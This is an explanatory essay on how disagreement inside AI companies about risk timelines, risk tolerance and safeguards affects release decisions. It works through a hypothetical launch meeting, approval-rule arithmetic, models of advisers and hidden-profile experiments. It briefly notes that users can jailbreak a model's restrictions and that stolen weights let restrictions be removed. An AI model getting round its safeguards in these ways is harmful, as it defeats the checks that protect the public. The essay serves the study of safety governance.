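# How disagreement inside companies over AI risk timelines and safeguards affects safety practice

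## What people in a company disagree about, and who decides

People who work for the same artificial intelligence (AI) company often disagree about how soon AI systems will become dangerous, how bad the danger is and which precautions would help. The company must still decide how many testers to hire, how long to test and whether to release a product. The stakes are highest at frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest capability available. But similar disputes arise at a bank that buys a chatbot or a hospital that adopts a diagnostic tool. A company's safety practice is what it does about safety, which can differ a good deal from what its staff believe or what it publishes.

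### A release meeting

In a hypothetical case, staff at a frontier AI company meet two weeks before the planned launch of a new model. Testers have checked whether the model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. It answered most of their written questions about laboratory work but lost track of the task in longer exercises.

Four people at the company disagree about the launch, though each would sincerely say they are arguing for safety. The researcher who ran the tests thinks the model would have done better with better prompting, and she expects its successor, due in six months, to clearly have the ability. She wants six more weeks of testing. The product head thinks the ability is years away and that a filter on dangerous requests will deal with any risk. He wants to launch on time and learn from real use. The security lead has little interest in the filter.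 She fears that someone will steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and she wants stronger storage before anything else happens. The chief executive expects a less careful rival to launch within the month, and believes a delay would give customers and influence to people who would use them worse.

This dispute combines at least five disagreements, one of which is about timelines. A risk timeline is a person's or company's estimate of when AI systems will be able to cause a given serious harm. The researcher's timeline is six months, while the product head's is several years.

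Even if a model could coach a novice through an attack, people would die only if some novice wanted to kill, obtained the materials and escaped notice. Two people who agree on when models will have that capability can therefore disagree widely about how likely a disaster is, and about whether it would kill ten people or a million.

People in a company also disagree about whether a proposed safeguard works. A safeguard is any measure to prevent or limit harm from an AI system, such as testing, monitoring, access limits, security or delay. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt safeguards of the kind the product head favours. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that get round its restrictions, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the restrictions. If the security lead is right about theft, even a perfect filter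 gives little protection.

Delay would lose the company revenue, but the chief executive also argues that it would be worse for safety. That argument depends on several forecasts: that the rival will launch soon, that it is less careful, that the company will lose influence by launching second, and that it would have used that influence well. Any of these could be false. The argument is also convenient for the chief executive, which does not refute it but is a reason to ask for evidence.

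Finally, people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that the launch had a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a mass killing. The researcher might find that intolerable, while the chief executive might think it is outweighed by the medical research the model would speed up. Further tests of the model would not settle their disagreement.

These disputes are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, sort the premises behind an opinion into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations. Data can settle a dispute about facts, and a well-chosen test can settle some disputes about causes. People who use a word differently need to explain what they mean by it, and people who want different things have to bargain. The researcher may call a capability dangerous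 if it would help one persistent novice in twenty, while the product head may call it dangerous only if it would help the typical novice. In that case, part of their disagreement about timelines is about the meaning of "dangerous", and an hour's conversation might do more to resolve it than six weeks of tests.

Koçak and colleagues also distinguish root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root disagreement were resolved. The product head's objection to more testing may derive from his timeline. If he came to expect the dangerous capability in six months, he might ask for the tests himself, but he would still disagree with the security lead about theft.

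The mix of disagreements is different at a company with an ordinary product. A bank's chatbot can already give a customer false information about a loan, so AI risk timelines hardly matter there. The staff can still disagree about how often the chatbot will do this, whether human review would catch it, what a late launch would cost, and how many misled customers are too many.

### Appetite and tolerance

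Corporate risk management distinguishes between risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk a company is willing to take in pursuit of its aims, and risk tolerance, the measurable limit it sets for a particular risk. NIST, the US government's standards agency, illustrates the difference in its 2025 cybersecurity guidance with an imaginary retailer. Under the retailer's appetite statement, disruptions to its customer websites "must be minimized". Under its tolerance statement, regional managers may permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. A manager can check compliance with the tolerance statement, but two managers could do opposite things and both believe they were following the appetite statement.

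*Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), a guide for company boards, describes a health service with a low appetite for risks to patient safety. The service aims to treat emergency patients within two hours but accepts that in 5% of cases someone whose life is not in danger may wait up to four. Writing down such numbers is uncomfortable, but it forces people who agreed on "patient safety" to find out whether they meant the same thing by it.

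*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating risk tolerance for AI as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, over a given period. Where severity is hard to quantify, it would accept a probability for a specific scenario, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Aviation regulators already set numerical limits like this. The US standard for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours.

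Frontier AI companies have mostly written capability thresholds rather than risk tolerances. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the company must add safeguards, whereas a risk tolerance is the amount of danger that people will accept. Most of the thresholds appear in safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules linking dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework, and most of the frameworks contain thresholds. Campos and colleagues point out that fixing any two of risk tolerance, model capability and safeguard strength determines the third. For example, if a company will accept an annual risk of one in a thousand, and the unprotected model carries a risk of one in a hundred, the safeguards must cut the risk tenfold. Without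 a stated tolerance, nobody can say how strong the safeguards must be, so people at the release meeting can't settle whether they are good enough.

According to Campos and colleagues, no AI developer had set an explicit tolerance of this kind as of early 2025; companies set one implicitly through the safeguards they chose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticises one developer's promise to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, because such words leave the limit to whoever applies them. Vague wording does, however, allow a researcher and a chief executive who disagree about the limit to sign the same document.

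A more deliberate way to get both people to agree is a conditional commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated condition is observed, whenever that happens. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, presents it as a compromise between people with short and long risk timelines. The researcher expects the promise to bring strong safeguards soon, while the product head expects it to require little beyond the tests. Neither has to persuade the other about dates, but they still have to agree on which test results meet the condition and which safeguards are enough.

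### Agreement, obedience and silence

If the meeting ended with a decision to launch on time and nobody objected, an outsider could not tell which of three different things had happened.

People may reach consensus, meaning they actually agree. In that case, the researcher has looked at the filter's results, changed her mind and would now make the same decision herself.

Or she may comply. She still thinks the launch is a mistake, but she accepts that the decision was not hers and helps carry it out. Amazon asks for this in its leadership principle "Have Backbone; Disagree and Commit", which requires leaders to challenge decisions they disagree with, then commit wholly once the company has decided. The rule lets a company act without waiting for everyone to agree. Its weakness in safety matters is that wholehearted commitment can look like a change of mind, and managers may forget that the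 objection still stands.

Disagreement may also go unspoken. A junior tester once saw the model complete the long exercise in an informal trial that isn't in the written results. He does not mention it, because a colleague who raised a similar worry last year missed a promotion soon afterwards. Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, argue that staff hold back when they come to believe that speaking up is dangerous or useless, and that they often build this belief from second-hand stories. The colleague may have missed the promotion for some other reason, but the story still keeps the tester quiet. Top managers may take the quiet "as signaling consensus and success", which gives them less reason to ask about concerns.

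A chair who suspects that people are withholding objections to a launch can appoint someone to argue against it. Authentic dissent, by contrast, comes from someone who holds the view. An appointed critic can raise objections that others have thought of, but cannot report a trial that only a junior tester saw.

### From belief to practice

Much of the argument is settled before the release meeting, because timelines mostly affect work that takes a long time to prepare. If the planners used the product head's timeline when they set the budget a year earlier, they hired four testers instead of the twelve the researcher had asked for, so the long exercises are unfinished and she now needs six weeks. Similarly, if secure storage for the weights takes a year to build, a company must start today if it expects to need it in one year but can wait if it expects to need it in three. Karnofsky describes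 a roadmap in which the company forecasts when a capability will arrive and staffs its security and safeguards teams to be ready by then.

NIST describes a similar process for cybersecurity. Senior leaders set priorities, a budget and a risk appetite. Managers turn that appetite into tolerances, and technical staff choose controls to fit them. Reports on the remaining risk go back to the leaders, who may revise their instructions. A belief can get lost at any of these steps. Rittenberg and Martens mention a division whose staff did not understand what risk a company policy was meant to reduce, so they ignored the policy and the division lost money.

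People also disagree about testing. How long and how hard testers look matters because a model that seems to lack an ability may show it with different prompts, further training or extra tools. Someone who doubts the danger will stop looking sooner. The choice of test matters too. Karnofsky contrasts realistic laboratory trials, which are slow and expensive, with simple question sets, which are cheap but easier for the model than the task that people fear. A model that fails the question set is probably far from dangerous, but one that passes might be close to dangerous or might have memorised similar questions from its training data. So question sets give clear answers while models are weak, but people dispute the results as models improve, which is when the company most needs the tests.

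The company's capability threshold determines which of these test results lead it to act. It can leave a buffer and act when a model comes near the dangerous ability, or it can wait for clear proof that the model has it. People who expect fast progress or distrust the tests prefer a wide buffer, while those who expect slow progress see it as acting early for no benefit.

At release approval, a company usually has options besides launching or not launching. It can offer the model to a few trusted customers, remove a feature, add monitoring or wait. When a risk exceeds tolerance, NIST advises staff to reduce it with further controls or share it, for instance through insurance. If that fails, they can ask their superiors to reconsider the tolerance, and if nothing makes the risk acceptable, they must avoid it. This advice suits website outages, but insurance does little about the harm from an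 epidemic. Reconsidering the tolerance also deserves some suspicion two weeks before a launch, because raising the limit is then easier than delaying the release.

Incidents after release test the same beliefs again. If a user extracts half of a dangerous recipe, someone has to decide whether this signals a larger problem, whether to withdraw the model while engineers investigate, and whether to tell anyone outside the company. Staff who thought harm unlikely before the launch can easily explain away an occasional incident. The company's conclusion then influences the next year's budget.

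### Who can say no

A decision right is the recognised authority to approve, block or delay something, such as a model's release. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. They argue that when the people who propose and carry out a decision do not bear most of its financial consequences, other people need to approve and monitor it, because otherwise the proposers can serve their own interests at the owners' expense.

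Fama and Jensen were writing about investors' money. When the possible harm falls on the public, the case for separate approval looks stronger, but the usual remedy, a board that answers to shareholders, fits less well because such a board does not automatically represent the public. People low in the organisation also often have the knowledge relevant to a decision, and it is hard to pass on. For example, the board will see one page about a model failure that the researcher knows in detail.

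In most companies, decision rights are spread over several levels. The technical team runs the tests and makes a proposal. A safety committee reviews the evidence and recommends a course. The chief executive or a deputy commonly makes the final decision, and the board oversees the chief executive. Frontier AI companies vary this pattern. METR reports that final authority rests with a chief scientist at one company and with the board or its risk committee at another. Campos and colleagues propose adding a named owner for each risk and an audit function shielded from peer pressure. At a firm that only buys AI products, the person who decides may be a purchasing manager who has never met an AI researcher.

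A safety committee that can only give advice has much less power than one that can block a launch. If it can only advise, the researcher has to persuade the chief executive, who in the imagined meeting is also the leading advocate of launching now. The default also matters when people fail to decide. Indecision benefits the product head if the model ships unless someone stops it, and the researcher if the model waits until someone approves it.

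### What the evidence can show

Research on how such disagreements affect safety practice comes from several methods, and each has a characteristic blind spot.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | What follows from stated assumptions, for instance about rivals in a race | Whether real companies fit the assumptions |
| Experiments | Whether a change in how a group deliberates causes a change in its decision | Whether people with careers and fortunes at stake would react the same way |
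| Surveys | How widely people hold a view and how far they differ | Whether the view altered any decision |
| Interviews | How a dispute unfolds, as participants saw it | How common the experience is |
| Statistical studies from other industries | Whether safety results vary with staffing, management or board structure across many firms | Whether the pattern is causal, and whether it carries over to AI |
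| Company rules | Who should decide, and by what standard | Whether anyone follows the rules under pressure |
| Case reports | That a certain sequence of events took place | What would have happened otherwise |

Direct evidence of cause and effect inside AI companies is scarce. There are few frontier companies to compare, and researchers cannot randomly assign disagreement to some of them. Comparing one company before and after a dispute is difficult because its models, competitors and staff changed in the same months. The gravest harms are rare or have never occurred, so researchers cannot count them as they would industrial injuries and must use substitutes such as testing time or postponed launches. Much of the remaining evidence is confidential. Outsiders learn about disputes mainly from former employees or leaked documents, and they seldom hear about objections that managers quietly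 accepted. Measuring the effect of a researcher's dissent would require knowing what each person present believed beforehand, and companies do not usually record that.

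## What formal models predict

Researchers who build formal models get around the shortage of records by assuming what each person believes, wants and can do, then working out mathematically what those people would decide. Economists designed most of these models for ordinary investment projects, but the models can be applied to the dispute over the launch with little change.

### How many people must approve

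*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models reviewers who reject some good projects and accept some bad ones. Everyone in the model wants the same outcome, and each reviewer reports only a yes or a no. A company with two reviewers can require both to say yes (a "hierarchy") or go ahead as soon as either does (a "polyarchy").

Suppose a reviewer at an AI company passes a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. If two independent reviewers must both approve, a safe model passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one approval is enough, a model is blocked only when both reviewers reject it, so a safe model passes with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Compared with using a single reviewer, requiring two approvals blocks 70%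 of the unsafe models that would have passed, but nearly doubles the share of safe models blocked, from 10% to 19%.

The two rules differ only when the reviewers split, so the choice between them depends on what the company should do in those cases. With these error rates, reviewers split on 18% of safe models and 42% of unsafe ones. If 900 of every 1,000 candidate models are safe, 162 safe models and 42 unsafe ones get a split review. Holding them all back is right if releasing an unsafe model does more than about 3.9 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. A bank might doubt that its chatbot's errors about loans are that harmful, but the ratio is surely far higher for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

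The answer also depends on how common unsafe models are. If ten in 1,000 are unsafe, a split review should stop a release only if the harm is at least about 42 times the benefit. So the researcher and the product head could agree about how bad a disaster would be and how good their reviewers are, but want different approval rules because one of them thinks unsafe models are rarer.

These figures depend heavily on the two reviewers making errors independently, as Sah and Stiglitz assume. If the two make identical errors, the pair performs like one reviewer, passing safe models with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.3. Most real pairs are somewhere in between. If the verdicts on unsafe models have a correlation of 0.5, the pair passes an unsafe model with probability 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, so the second signature provides only half the protection the company expected. If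 their errors about safe models are still independent, the company continues to block 19% of those.

A second colleague who reads the researcher's report will miss whatever her tests missed. The security lead, who thinks about theft, is more likely to catch a different problem. In this model, an independent reviewer adds value even if their judgment is no better than anyone else's, because they make different mistakes. To get more from the second signature, a company could have the second reviewer run different tests or reach a verdict before hearing the first one.

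Treating the error rates as fixed is also risky. Sah and Stiglitz find, under some simplifying assumptions, that reviewers who can choose how strict to be are less strict when both must approve than when one approval is enough. This can be reasonable, because a colleague will also check each project, and two reviewers who were each as strict as a lone reviewer would reject too many good projects. But if each relaxes enough to pass 95% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones, together they pass about 90% of safe models and 25% of unsafe ones, which is barely better than one strict reviewer. Executives who had multiplied the old error rates would believe that only 9% of unsafe models were getting through.

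Companies can require more signatures. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how many members of a committee should have to agree. The results below assume independent reviewers with the original error rates.

| Approvals required | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Both of two | 81% | 9% |
| Either of two | 99% | 51% |
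| At least two of three | 97% | 22% |
| At least four of five | 92% | 3% |
| All five | 59% | 0.2% |

If each of five people can veto a release, almost no unsafe model gets out, but the company also blocks two in every five safe ones. If a single dissenter can be outvoted, the company releases 92% of safe models and 3% of unsafe ones. That rule releases more safe models and fewer unsafe ones than the two-signature rule, though it takes up the time of three more people. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a committee should require more than a simple majority if its members are more likely to pass a bad project than to reject a good one, and if releasing everything unscreened would do more harm than good. They also find that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the requirement should grow by less than the membership does. A company that doubles its safety committee and still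 requires unanimity has therefore probably made the rule too strict.

Sah and Stiglitz point out that a rule requiring both approvals selects the same projects as a rule that lets everything go ahead unless someone vetoes it, provided that passing messages takes no effort. In a company it does take effort, and a reviewer with a veto has to tell the others about an objection, whereas a reviewer whose signature is required can just not sign. If the junior tester who saw the model complete the long exercise held a veto and said nothing, the model would ship, but if the launch needed his signature, someone would at least have to ask him for it.

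At the imagined meeting, the researcher and the chief executive disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so the assumption that everyone wants the same thing doesn't hold. A veto lets whoever tolerates the least risk set the limit for the whole company, even if all five reviewers read the evidence correctly. That may be the right limit, but the error rates can't show whether it is. The reviewers in the model also get their evidence without effort and never hide it.

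### Disagreement as a reason to look

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who must work to find evidence. The adviser and a decision maker both want a decision as close as possible to the truth, which neither knows. They start with different beliefs about it, and each knows what the other believes. The adviser is more likely to find a piece of evidence by working harder, and can withhold evidence but not fake it.

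Suppose the chief executive's best guess is that the new model needs two more weeks of testing, and the researcher's is six. If they found new evidence as informative as what each already knew, each would move halfway towards the estimate it indicated. The researcher expects it to indicate about six weeks, which would move the chief executive from two to four. Che and Kartik measure the loss from a decision by the square of its distance from the right answer, so the researcher expects the evidence to cut the chief executive's error from four weeks to two and the loss from 16 to 4. An adviser who already agreed with the chief executive would also value the evidence for its accuracy, but would not expect it to move the chief executive's estimate in any particular direction. The researcher therefore has an extra reason to look for evidence, which Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive.

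She also has a reason to hide some of what she finds. If she finds evidence that no further testing is needed, she would favor three weeks, but the chief executive would favor one if he saw it. If she says nothing, he might stay at two, which is closer to her new view. But he knows she has this incentive, so when she reports nothing, he suspects that she is hiding a reassuring result and allows less than two weeks. Che and Kartik call this reaction rational prejudice. It gives her another reason to work hard at finding evidence, since she does badly if she has none to show.

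An adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker searches harder for information but shares it less fully. Che and Kartik show that, when advisers are equally able, the decision maker should choose one who disagrees at least slightly. When the disagreement is small, the adviser conceals hardly anything, so the extra effort is worth more than the lost information. They do not show that a large disagreement is better than a small one, and nobody has measured how much disagreement would be best at an AI company.

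The result applies more clearly to disagreements about facts and forecasts than to disagreements about acceptable risk. If the researcher shared the chief executive's forecast but was less willing to take risks, she would have no reason to expect new evidence to persuade him, and Che and Kartik find that a slight difference of this kind need not help him at all. But the two kinds of disagreement can reinforce each other. Someone who wants more caution has a much stronger incentive to run tests if she expects them to reveal danger than if she doubts they will find anything.

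Che and Kartik also consider what happens if the decision maker hands the decision to the adviser. In the example, the researcher then has a reason to work harder, because she can act on whatever she finds. She also has a reason to work less, because she can order six weeks of testing without finding anything. In the main comparison, this complacency outweighs the gain in initiative, so her effort falls. The chief executive, who now has to persuade her, works harder to find evidence of his own.

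This conclusion complicates the case for giving a safety team power over releases, since the arithmetic of approvals suggested that requiring a second signature can stop most unsafe models. The two results can both be true because Sah and Stiglitz ask how a company uses the evidence its reviewers already have, whereas Che and Kartik ask who will gather more. If nobody is looking hard for reassuring evidence either, giving the safety team authority makes the people who want to launch look for some of it. Che and Kartik compare only full control with none, leaving aside arrangements such as a veto. They also assume that the decision maker responds to evidence as much as it warrants. If the chief executive would launch whatever the researcher found, she would gain nothing by persuading him and have little reason to put extra effort into the tests.

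The model also leaves out careers. Its adviser hides evidence that contradicts her own opinion, whereas the frightened employees Morrison and Milliken describe hide evidence that contradicts their managers' opinions, as the junior tester did. A chief executive who took the tester's silence to mean that a worried employee had found nothing alarming would be wrong, because the tester had hidden alarming evidence.

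### How colleagues come to agree

A company can lose its differences of opinion without anyone trying to suppress them. A manager wants to hire people who will make good decisions unsupervised. If she expects dangerous AI within a few years, she will think applicants who agree with her have better judgment. A manager who expects it much later will likewise favour applicants who share that view. Applicants also prefer employers whose plans make sense to them.

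Two mild preferences of this sort can have a large effect. Suppose that half of all applicants share the manager's risk timeline. She makes offers to 60% of those who share it and 30% of those who don't. The first group accepts 80% of its offers, and the second accepts 40%. For every 100 applicants in each group, the company hires 48 who share her timeline and 12 who don't, so 80% of new staff agree with her. If those who disagree also leave sooner, the share rises further. Shared experience has a similar effect, since people who worked on the same projects have seen the same successes and false alarms.

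Van den Steen (2010), in *Culture Clash*, models corporate culture as shared beliefs and values. He concludes that people who share them delegate more, monitor one another less, put more effort into carrying out decisions, coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less time trying to influence one another. The disadvantage is that they experiment less and collect less information.

In Che and Kartik's terms, someone who shares the chief executive's view has no one to persuade, and so has less reason to gather information. The gains that Van den Steen lists may easily outweigh this loss for a team that has to ship working software by a fixed date. But collecting information is most of the job for a team that has to find out whether the software is dangerous, and less monitoring is a doubtful benefit there. Agreement also weakens the approval rules, because people who hold the same beliefs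 are likely to make the same mistakes. A company could respond by hiring people with a wider range of beliefs for testing and review than for other work, though this would cause more friction between departments.

None of this favours either side of the argument about timelines. A company whose staff all expect disaster within three years may build strong safeguards, but it faces little internal pressure to check whether those safeguards address the right risks. Van den Steen's model describes the effects of agreement whether or not the shared belief is true.

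### Leaving the dispute unresolved

In their 1963 book on the behaviour of firms, Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a shifting coalition whose members want different things and never fully settle their conflicts. In most economic models, by contrast, someone eventually makes the decision that seems best. Cyert and March argued that a company keeps functioning through what they called quasi-resolution: departments pursue their own goals separately, the company attends to goals one after another, and spare resources let it satisfy several groups at once. *Content and process*, by Gaba and Joseph, reviews the tradition that grew out of the book.

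An AI company run in this way might push a launch through in the spring, turn to safety after an embarrassing incident in the summer, and worry about its finances in the autumn. No one asks how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. The researcher and the product head each get their way for a few months, so both can believe the company is basically on their side. While money is plentiful, the company can pay for both more testers and a fast launch, so the disagreement hardly shows until the budget shrinks.

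Pursuing goals in turn can work better than pursuing them all at once. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, simulated organisations whose members had to pursue many weakly related goals at once and could not trade one off against another. The members rarely found a change that improved performance on every goal, so they stayed as they were. For example, if a change has an even chance of helping each of five unrelated goals, it has only a 1 in 32 chance of helping all five. The simulated organisations did better across the full range of goals when managers concentrated on a single goal, gave different goals to different departments, or changed the goal over time.

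The finding depends on people being unable to weigh one goal against another, and on the company having time to fix what it neglected. A company that attends to growth this year and to the security of its model weights next year cannot recover weights stolen in between. The outcome also depends on what the company does by default. If it has a launch date and nobody can agree on a change, the model ships on that date.

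Attention doesn't always rotate so mechanically, either. Gaba and Joseph describe a study of fleet decisions in which airlines responded more strongly to poor safety when profits were low. The proposed explanation is that managers prioritized whatever threatened the company's survival, and an accident could ruin an airline already in trouble. An AI company might likewise respond to a danger that would destroy its own business, but there is less reason to expect this when most of the harm would fall on other people.

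### Starting now or in a year

Whether a company can put off safety work until next year without harm depends partly on when danger arrives. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build, and managers must decide whether to start now or wait a year. The safeguard will be ready at the end of year two if they start now and at the end of year three if they wait. Assume for simplicity that the danger arrives on a single date and does all its harm at once, and that a finished safeguard prevents the harm completely.

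Their decision depends entirely on the chance that danger arrives during the third year, because neither choice protects against danger in the first two years and both have the safeguard in place after the third.

Modelers often represent an uncertain arrival time with an exponential distribution, in which the chance of arrival over the next month stays the same until the event happens. If someone's median estimate is *m* years, the probability that danger has not arrived after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*), so the probability that it arrives in the third year is 2^(−2/*m*) − 2^(−3/*m*). This is 0.630 − 0.500 = 0.130 for a manager with a median of three years, and 0.8706 − 0.8123, or about 0.058, for one with a median of ten years.

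A manager who wants to minimise expected losses starts now if that probability multiplied by the harm is greater than the saving from waiting. The harm must be more than about 7.7 times the saving with the three-year median, and more than about 17 times with the ten-year median. If waiting would save $10 million, managers with these two medians disagree about starting only when the harm would cost between roughly $77 million and $172 million. Both would wait if the harm were smaller and start now if it were larger, so they should make the same decision about a disaster costing billions, even though their timelines differ by seven years.

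A very short timeline can weaken the case for starting a two-year project. At the release meeting, the researcher expects the dangerous ability in six months. If that is her median, she gives only a 0.047 probability to the ability arriving in the third year, less than the manager with the ten-year median does, because she thinks it will probably arrive before the project could finish. In this calculation, the case for starting is strongest for someone with a median of about 1.7 years. The researcher would do better to ask for something quicker, such as a delay to the launch.

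That conclusion changes if the harm builds up over time, as it might when many people misuse a model month after month. Danger that arrives in the first year then also makes the third year worse. If the company waits, a manager with a three-year median expects it to be exposed to danger for 44% of the third year, and one with a ten-year median expects 16%. They disagree about whether to start if a full year of harm would cost between about 2.3 and 6.3 times the saving. The researcher, who expects exposure for nearly all of the third year, now has the strongest reason of the three to start.

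The exponential distribution may also hide differences between people. Anyone who accepts it with a median of ten years also accepts a 19% chance that danger arrives within three. A product head who says "ten years" may mean eight or twelve, but certainly not three. He would give the third year a probability close to zero and refuse to start work on a safeguard for almost any size of harm. Asking colleagues for the chance of danger in each of the next few years, as well as for a single date, helps reveal such differences. The calculation also ignores what the company might learn by waiting. A year's delay could reveal a cheaper design or show that the planned safeguard would not have worked.

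### When people doubt the safeguard

Suppose the managers also disagree about whether the safeguard would work. One gives it a 0.9 chance of preventing the harm, and another gives it 0.1. Each manager multiplies the probability of danger in the third year by the chance they give the safeguard, then compares the expected harm prevented with the saving from waiting.

| Median date of danger | Chance that the safeguard works | Start now if the harm is more than |
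|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.9 | 8.5 times the saving |
| 10 years | 0.9 | 19 times the saving |
| 3 years | 0.1 | 77 times the saving |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 172 times the saving |

The disagreement over effectiveness changes the required harm by a factor of nine, compared with about 2.2 for the disagreement over timelines. Someone who expects danger in ten years and trusts the safeguard is much more willing to start than someone who expects danger in three years and thinks the safeguard is useless. If the second person votes to wait, a chief executive might wrongly conclude that that person isn't worried, when they may be asking for a different safeguard or a delay.

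These numbers are illustrations, and different ones could reverse the result. If the two managers put the safeguard's chance of working at 0.9 and 0.5, their disagreement over effectiveness would make only a 1.8-fold difference, slightly less than their disagreement over dates. If their median dates were three and 100 years away, the disagreement over dates would make a 19-fold difference. But a ninefold disagreement over a safeguard is easy to imagine, such as one between a product head who has watched a filter stop every ordinary request and a security lead who expects a thief to remove it. This kind of disagreement may also be easier to reduce than one over dates, because the company can hire people to attack the filter this month, while a dispute about what models will do in ten years may not be settled until those models exist.

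### Promising to act on a condition

Safety frameworks rely heavily on conditional commitments, which Karnofsky presented as a way for people to act together without agreeing on dates. The timing calculation supports part of his argument. Once everyone accepts that the ability exists, the manager with the three-year median and the one with the ten-year median no longer disagree about when it will arrive. If they also trust the safeguard equally, they should want it to the same degree.

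The promise does not, however, resolve disagreement over whether the safeguard would work. If harm is certain without the safeguard, a manager who thinks it has a 0.9 chance of working will consider it worth building when the harm exceeds about 1.1 times the safeguard's cost. For a manager who gives it a 0.1 chance, the harm must exceed ten times the cost. Both can sign the same promise today and discover this disagreement only once the condition is met.

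Lead times are a more serious problem. If a safeguard takes two years to build and a company promises to start when a dangerous ability appears, it will spend those two years unprotected. To be ready in time, it has to act on an earlier sign, such as a model that can help an expert through laboratory work but not yet a novice. People then have to agree on how long after the sign the danger will arrive. Those who expect danger soon often do so because they expect fast progress, so they will tend to expect a short interval. Suppose the researcher's median for it is one year and the product head's is four, with exponential arrival as before. If work starts at the sign, she believes there is a 75% chance that danger will arrive before the safeguard is ready, while he puts the chance at 29%. They no longer have to agree on dates, but they still disagree about how much warning they will get.

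A company can avoid some of this by promising to hold back a model until the safeguard is ready. Staff can withhold a release as soon as they see the test results, so the two years become a product delay instead of a period of danger. This is probably the best use of a conditional commitment, and it gives managers who expect to reach the condition soon a reason to start building the safeguard early. The promise doesn't protect against theft of an unreleased model's weights or harm from the company's own use of the model. It may also become very expensive to keep. A company that has prepared nothing would have to give up two years of sales, which would give its executives a strong incentive to decide that the condition didn't apply.

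Cheap preparation can make agreement easier. Suppose that design work accounts for a quarter of the safeguard's cost, that postponing it would save a quarter as much as postponing the whole project, and that doing it now would leave only a year of building. The company could then wait a year to decide on the rest and still have the safeguard by the end of year two. The manager with the three-year median would want the design work done now if the harm were more than 1.9 times the saving from postponing the whole project, and the one with the ten-year median if it were more than 4.3 times that saving. Both would therefore agree to begin the design when the harm was between 7.7 and 17 times that saving, the range where they disagreed about starting the full project.

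Companies may also notice the condition late. If staff test a model every six months, a dangerous ability that appears at a random moment goes unnoticed for three months on average, even with perfect tests. If each round has a 30% chance of missing it, independently of the others, the average delay rises to about five and a half months. If every round uses the same weak method, the misses are not independent, and the company could keep missing the ability until it changes the method. Any buffer between the condition and the real danger must be wide enough to cover this delay.

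Finally, people may disagree about whether the condition has been met. Each reviewer in the approval model recognises an unsafe model 70% of the time. If the safeguards take effect only when two independent reviewers agree that a model has crossed the threshold, they cover 49% of unsafe models, and the other 51% are released without them. The release rate is also 51% when either reviewer can approve a release alone, because under both rules an unsafe model gets through if even one reviewer fails to recognise it. Requiring agreement therefore gives a veto over the safeguards to whichever reviewer is more willing to launch.

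If one reviewer's alarm is enough to trigger restrictions, only 9% of unsafe models go unrestricted, but the company also restricts 19% of safe ones. Executives who signed the promise because they thought its condition was years away may find those unnecessary restrictions hard to accept when the product is theirs. They will find it easier to agree on who declares the condition met, and what happens to the model in the meantime, before anyone knows which launch the promise will stop.

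## Experiments on dissent, debate and warning signs

In formal models, people who meet to make a decision either use what they know or have a reason to hide it. Psychologists have tested this assumption by giving groups a problem whose best answer no member can work out alone. Other researchers have compared sincere disagreement with disagreement from people asked to dissent, studied how people react to near misses, and paid forecasters to debate whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

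### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose three people at an AI company must choose between launching on time and delaying. Of eleven equally important facts, seven favour delaying and four favour launching. All three people know the four facts for launching and one of the facts for delaying, and each knows two more facts for delaying that the others don't. Each person therefore counts four facts for launching against three for delaying, and favours launching before they meet. If they pooled everything they knew, they would count seven facts for delaying against four for launching.

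Researchers call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used the same numbers to explain why discussion often fails to correct the mistake. A fact is more likely to come up when three people know it than when one does, because any of the three can mention it. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

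If each person mentions any given fact with probability 0.3, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. On average, the group then hears 2.6 facts for launching and 2.5 for delay, so the two sides seem about even. If they prefer launching and so mention each fact in its favour with probability 0.5, the group hears an average of 3.5 facts for launching and still 2.5 for delay.

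Stasser and Titus tested the idea on 228 psychology students in groups of four, who had to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In 18 groups, every member read all of this, and 83% of those groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read about all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, though together the members still had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

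Discussion tended to strengthen the error. Where the experimenters had steered all four members towards B, 61% of participants preferred B before the discussion and 75% preferred it afterwards. Seven groups with divided information still chose A, and each included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

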